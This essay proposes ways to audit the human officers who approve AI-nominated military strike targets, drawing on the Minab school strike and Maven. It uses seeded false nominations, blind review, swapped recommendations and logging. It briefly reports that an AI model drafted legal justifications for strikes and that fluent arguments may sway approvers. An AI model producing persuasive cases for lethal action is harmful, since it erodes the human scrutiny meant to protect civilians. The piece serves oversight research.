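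Suppose an approver rejects 10 of 1,000 nominations. If 10 were wrong and she rejected exactly those, her review was perfect. If 200 were wrong, she caught at most 10 of them, and the force attacked at least 190 objects it should have left alone. She may have caught none, because all 10 she rejected could have been lawful targets.

The rate combines the software's errors with two habits of the approver:

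override rate = (share wrong × share of those she rejects) + (share right × share of those she rejects).

The careful approver from the invented district rejects 80 per cent of wrong nominations and 5 per cent of right ones. If the software's precision is 99 per cent, her override rate is 5.8 per cent. The hurried approver rejects 10 per cent of wrong nominations and no right ones, so if the precision is 48 per cent, his override rate is 5.2 per cent. An auditor comparing only their override rates would see almost no difference between them, although she rejects wrong nominations at eight times his rate.

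### Putting errors in on purpose

To separate these quantities, an auditor needs nominations she already knows to be true or false. In an exercise, testers can mix false nominations into the queue and count how many the approvers reject. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, using software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

Suppose an approver reviews 600 nominations, 60 of them false, and rejects 45 of the false ones, or 75 per cent. With only 60 false nominations, luck could have raised or lowered her score, and a standard 95 per cent interval (Wilson's formula) runs from about 63 to 84 per cent.

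The testers also have to count how many of the 540 genuine targets she rejects, since someone who rejected everything would catch all 60 errors. If she rejects 27, or 5 per cent, her approval has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.25 = 3.8. A force that wants 95 per cent of its strikes to hit lawful targets would then need to pair her with software that has a precision of at least 83 per cent. At the two ends of the interval, the required precision is 88 or 76 per cent. The test shows that she does not approve targets automatically, but it gives only a rough estimate of the precision her software needs.

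Narrowing the interval to about five points either side would take roughly 290 false nominations. If one nomination in ten is false, an approver would have to review 2,900 nominations, which would take 48 hours at a minute each. A unit can save time by pooling results from many approvers, but the pooled figure could hide one officer who catches none of the false ones.

Her score of 75 per cent could also hide a serious weakness. She might have caught all 40 visible errors, such as a photograph of a water tanker labelled "launcher", but only five of the 20 records with a missing fact, such as building 212 without its clinic. Her catch rate for missing facts would then be only 25 per cent, and a missing fact led to the strike on the school at Minab. Testers should therefore report the catch rates for the two kinds of error separately. They also have to leave some trace of the clinic outside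 the fused picture, because otherwise she would have no way to find out about it.

Some of the false nominations should come with a persuasive case for attacking. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Military Times, 2026) reports that, inside Maven, Claude drafted legal justifications for strikes. An approver who would reject a wrong label on its own might accept it when it comes with a fluent argument that the attack is lawful.

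The method's main weakness is that testers insert only the mistakes they can imagine. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, describes a military research test in which eight Marines tried to fool software trained to detect Marines. Some somersaulted, some hid under a cardboard box and one pretended to be a fir tree, and the software missed them all. Testing approvers requires similar inventiveness, preferably from people who gain nothing if the unit passes.

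People also look harder when they know they are in an exercise, and an error rate of one in ten keeps them more alert than one in a hundred would. Testers could avoid both problems by adding false nominations to a real queue without telling the approver. But if she approved one, it could become a real strike unless a hidden lock stopped it, and a commander might reasonably refuse that risk.

### Hiding the answer, or changing it

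An auditor can also give the evidence to reviewers who haven't seen the software's answer. Suppose approvers accepted 96 per cent of a batch of nominations, while reviewers who saw only the images and reports found a lawful target in 70 per cent of the same batch. The 26-point gap would suggest that the software's answer strongly influenced the approvers.

Disagreement between blind reviewers and people who saw the software's label doesn't show who was right. The label may have added real information, for instance if the software used radar data that the blind reviewers didn't have. Agreement can mislead too, if the reviewers see only the cropped image that the software selected, or if some objects fool both people and software. The batch must also include objects that the software did not nominate. Otherwise reviewers can guess that every object they see was nominated, and the review is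 no longer blind.

Changing the recommendation is a more direct test. The force takes closed cases and recreates the screens that approvers originally saw. Testers show some officers a recommendation to strike and others a recommendation to hold, with the same evidence. In other copies of the cases, they keep the recommendation and change the evidence, for example by swapping in a newer image.

| What the screen shows | Approver A approves | Approver B approves |
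|---|---|---|
| Strike recommended, evidence for a strike | 98% | 97% |
| Strike recommended, evidence against | 94% | 25% |
| Hold recommended, evidence for a strike | 12% | 80% |
| Hold recommended, evidence against | 5% | 4% |

Changing the recommendation moves Officer A's approval rate by nearly 90 percentage points, while changing the evidence moves it by at most 7. Officer B responds mainly to the evidence. As long as the software recommends strikes only on good evidence, nobody could distinguish the two officers by their approvals.

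B also follows the recommendation to some extent, which isn't a fault. If the software is usually right, its recommendation is evidence, and an officer who ignored it would make more mistakes. A's result is the worrying one because her approval hardly depends on anything except the recommendation.

Holbrook and colleagues' drone experiment used the same principle, since the robot's advice was random. If the test uses serving officers and real cases, the officers may remember a case or become suspicious when the recommendation contradicts everything else on the screen. A replay also contains only what the force saved. Replaying the Minab entry with the old pictures could show whether officers follow Maven, but not whether they would have found the school.

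### Checking approved targets afterwards

Armed forces already compare strikes with later evidence when they assess the damage. In the first two stages of a US assessment, as Cohen describes them, assessors check basic facts such as whether the strike hit and damaged the intended target. A strike on the wrong building can pass both stages, because the missile may have landed exactly where staff aimed it. The third stage, which nobody had ordered for the school by early July, is more likely to reveal a mistaken identification.

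Cohen's account suggests that such reviews may not happen because their results might be unwelcome. In 2025 a third-stage assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency undermined President Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. The assessment angered the White House, and the agency's director later lost his job. One of Cohen's sources said that leaders at the Pentagon and CENTCOM didn't want a repeat. A US official gave a different reason, citing a separate investigation.

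To estimate its error rate, a force also needs to investigate a random sample of strikes, including those nobody has complained about. If investigators examined 100 strikes and found no wrong targets, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, which would mean 390 mistakes among the 13,000 targets of the war's first 38 days. The sample would also exclude lawful targets that approvers refused, and some strikes may leave too little evidence to identify what was hit.

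Outsiders have even less evidence. Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* (2026), a newsletter, relays Airwars' figures for Somalia. Airwars documented 64 strikes attributed to US forces in the two years before Maven arrived and 153 in the two years after, while the civilian death toll rose from at least 25 to at least 79. That is about 0.4 deaths per strike before and 0.5 after. But in the same period the US military also loosened its rules and let people lower in the chain of command approve strikes, which is another possible cause of the rise.

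### A death in Iraq that the military could not trace

On the night of 2 February 2024, US aircraft attacked sites in Iraq and Syria. One strike hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres away. Bloomberg News' *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes* reported Schuyler Moore's remark that Maven had helped to find targets for more than 85 strikes that night. The military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi unintentionally and sent his family a letter of condolence.

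Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that when its investigators and The Independent asked whether AI had caused the error, a CENTCOM spokesperson first said a comprehensive internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described.

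The two answers don't strictly contradict each other, because an investigator will find no indication of AI in a file that doesn't record its use. Airwars has read hundreds of the military's civilian harm assessments and says that investigators didn't look into the technology behind the choice of target in any of them. If AI use isn't recorded, finding no indication of it isn't evidence that people chose the target unaided. Nobody can rerun this case with a different recommendation, because the military can't say whether there was a recommendation.

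The legal scholar Jessica Dorsey argues in The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) that states have a duty to know whether AI played a part in each of their strikes. Part of the record should be easy to keep, because by mid-2025 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had a standard disclosure for intelligence products made with AI. If that disclosure stayed with the product into the strike file, a spokesperson could look up whether AI played a part in the strike.

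To reconstruct an approval, investigators would need the software's version and output, the screen as the approver saw it, the dates of the sources, and a log of what she opened and for how long. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March 2026 whether a human had verified the accuracy of the target at Minab. Without such a record, an answer of "yes" could mean anything from an hour's work to a click. Even a good log would not show whether the approver was reading, since a file could stay open for ten minutes while she was on the phone.

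### How long did the approver have?

Without logs, one can only estimate review time from the workload. Suppose 12 approvers each work an eight-hour shift and spend three quarters of it reviewing. Together they have 72 hours of review time, or 4,320 minutes, which allows an average of six minutes for each of 720 nominations. If two officers must approve every target, each has three minutes to review it.

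An average of six minutes can result from very different practices. Suppose 600 of the 720 are fixed sites from old lists and 120 are new. The approvers could spend one minute confirming each old site and 31 minutes on each new one, or seven minutes on each old site and only one on each new one.

The number of strikes per day is even weaker evidence, because staff prepare many targets long beforehand and the count omits nominations that approvers refused. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) provides more useful evidence. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation said that preparing lists of proposed targets used to take hours, and that Maven condensed much of this work into several minutes before the attack on Iran. That is worrying, but it describes how quickly staff assembled the lists, and a lawyer or commander could then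 have spent anywhere from no time to half an hour reviewing an entry.

### What an approver needs

Time to review a target is of little use to an officer who can see only a label. Dorsey argues that commanders should have access to the underlying intelligence so that they can question the choice of target themselves. That access should include the dates of the sources.

An approver must also be competent to judge what she sees. CSET recommends that operators involved in lethal operations pass examinations for their role, and that units renew their certification regularly. Renewal matters because the software changes. In October 2026, Shyam Sankar of Palantir said that the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's AI, with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). That may be true, but a catch rate measured with one language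 model may not hold for another that writes more persuasively or leaves out different facts.

In the policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose that a specific person in the chain of command be accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended force. Operators would have to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage, and the system would keep logs and a readable trace of its reasoning. "Carefully" is hard to enforce as it stands. It could be defined as catching a minimum share of the errors inserted in a test, which an inspector could check.

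Their recommendations don't include any protection for the accountable officer if she refuses. She needs to be able to reject a nomination without damaging her career, or the time and evidence will be wasted. To test for this, a force could repeat the inserted-error exercise with a senior commander in the room asking why the queue is so long, and measure how far the catch rate falls. Over several years, it could also compare the promotion rates of officers who refuse often and officers who rarely do, allowing for the quality of the nominations each group received.

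### Palantir's recheck

After Minab, Palantir added AI to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it has already caught some anomalies, but didn't say how many. Sankar rejects reports that staff relied too much on Maven and thinks human error was the likely cause. In Asianet Newsable's *PLTR Stock At Record High*, he says the new AI "actually double checks more of the work outside the process that we own".

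Such a check can help an approver if it gives her a fact she didn't have. According to Albergotti, reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the Minab site unless they compared current and older satellite pictures. Software could make that comparison for every fixed target and show her both pictures. The Decoder mentions targeting experts who similarly hope that automated checks against public maps could flag anomalies for people to review. An approver who reads "a public map shows a clinic here" has a reason to stop the strike and someone to call.

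A reviewer who sees only a green tick is trusting one program to check another from the same company. Suppose 50 of 1,000 old records are wrong, and reviewers without the tool catch half, so 25 wrong targets get through. The tool flags 20 of the 50, and staff remove them. If the reviewers check the rest as carefully as before, they catch half of the remaining 30, and 15 get through. If they instead approve everything the tool didn't flag, all 30 get through, five more than without the tool.

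A tool that flagged 40 of the 50 errors would be an improvement even if the reviewers stopped checking. Relying on a machine instead of people therefore does harm when the machine catches fewer errors than the people did. An auditor can check whether people have come to rely on the tool by running the inserted-error test with it on and off. If, among the errors the tool misses, approvers catch half with it off but only a fifth with it on, they have started to depend on it.

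A flag also needs to affect whether a strike can proceed. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes CNN reporting that commanders ignored repeated alerts about old intelligence before the strike. They might have ignored another program's warning too. A force could block a flagged strike until a named officer finds newer evidence or records why she is going ahead without it.

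If the tool also flagged 10 per cent of the 950 correct records, that rule would require staff to resolve 115 flags, only 20 of them real errors. At ten minutes each, this would take about 19 hours. Officers would find nothing wrong about five times out of six, and might soon start clearing flags without reading them.

### Tempo, staff and an enemy who does not wait

Commanders have good reasons to resist anything that slows them down. In a video message quoted in GhanaWeb's *US military confirms use of advanced AI tools in war against Iran*, Admiral Cooper said that AI helps leaders make smarter decisions "faster than the enemy can react". If an approver spends ten minutes reviewing a strike on a launcher that fires after five, the launcher may hit her own side before she decides.

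This is an objection to giving approvers more time, but not to testing them, because exercises and replays of closed cases don't delay any strike. The tests also measure the loss that worries commanders, since testers count the lawful targets an approver wrongly refuses as well as the errors she catches.

Taking less care does not necessarily make a force more effective either. Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan. Special operations missions succeeded more often as they harmed civilians less often. This correlation may exist because well-run units are better at both, but a missile that hits a school has also failed to hit a military target.

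Staffing is a harder problem. Under Rosen and Anderson-Samways's proposed rule, reviewing 1,000 targets for ten minutes at each of the six steps of the kill chain would take 1,000 hours, or 125 people each working an eight-hour shift. A force with a cell of 20 would have to review fewer targets or hire more people. The Pentagon has instead cut its civilian-harm teams by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 staff.

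However, Sankar says that one person can now do in four hours what used to take 50 people two weeks, or 4,000 hours of work if each week is 40 hours. He is promoting his product, and he gave no details of the tasks. But if the claim is even roughly true, a force could use 1 per cent of the time it saves for checking. That would be about 40 hours, ten times as long as the task now takes.

An enemy could also exploit what the tests reveal. If he learned that approvers refuse every target near a clinic, he would have a reason to park launchers beside clinics. This justifies keeping the results from the public, though not from Congress or independent testers. The tests are also more necessary because an enemy can feed the software false sensor data to produce wrong nominations. The software's precision in peacetime trials is then a poor guide to its precision in war, and the force would depend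 on its approvers to notice the errors.

Commanders would object most to a rule that required them to stop some or all strikes after a bad result. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) argues that nothing requires the Pentagon, after grave harm to civilians, to pause, submit to an independent audit and account publicly for what happened. Halting a whole campaign could leave troops exposed, and an enemy might try to provoke a halt by placing civilians near its launchers. A narrower rule would suspend only the kind of target nomination that had failed. After Minab, it would have suspended strikes on each fixed site with old records until somebody had looked at a new image of it, while attacks on launchers continued.
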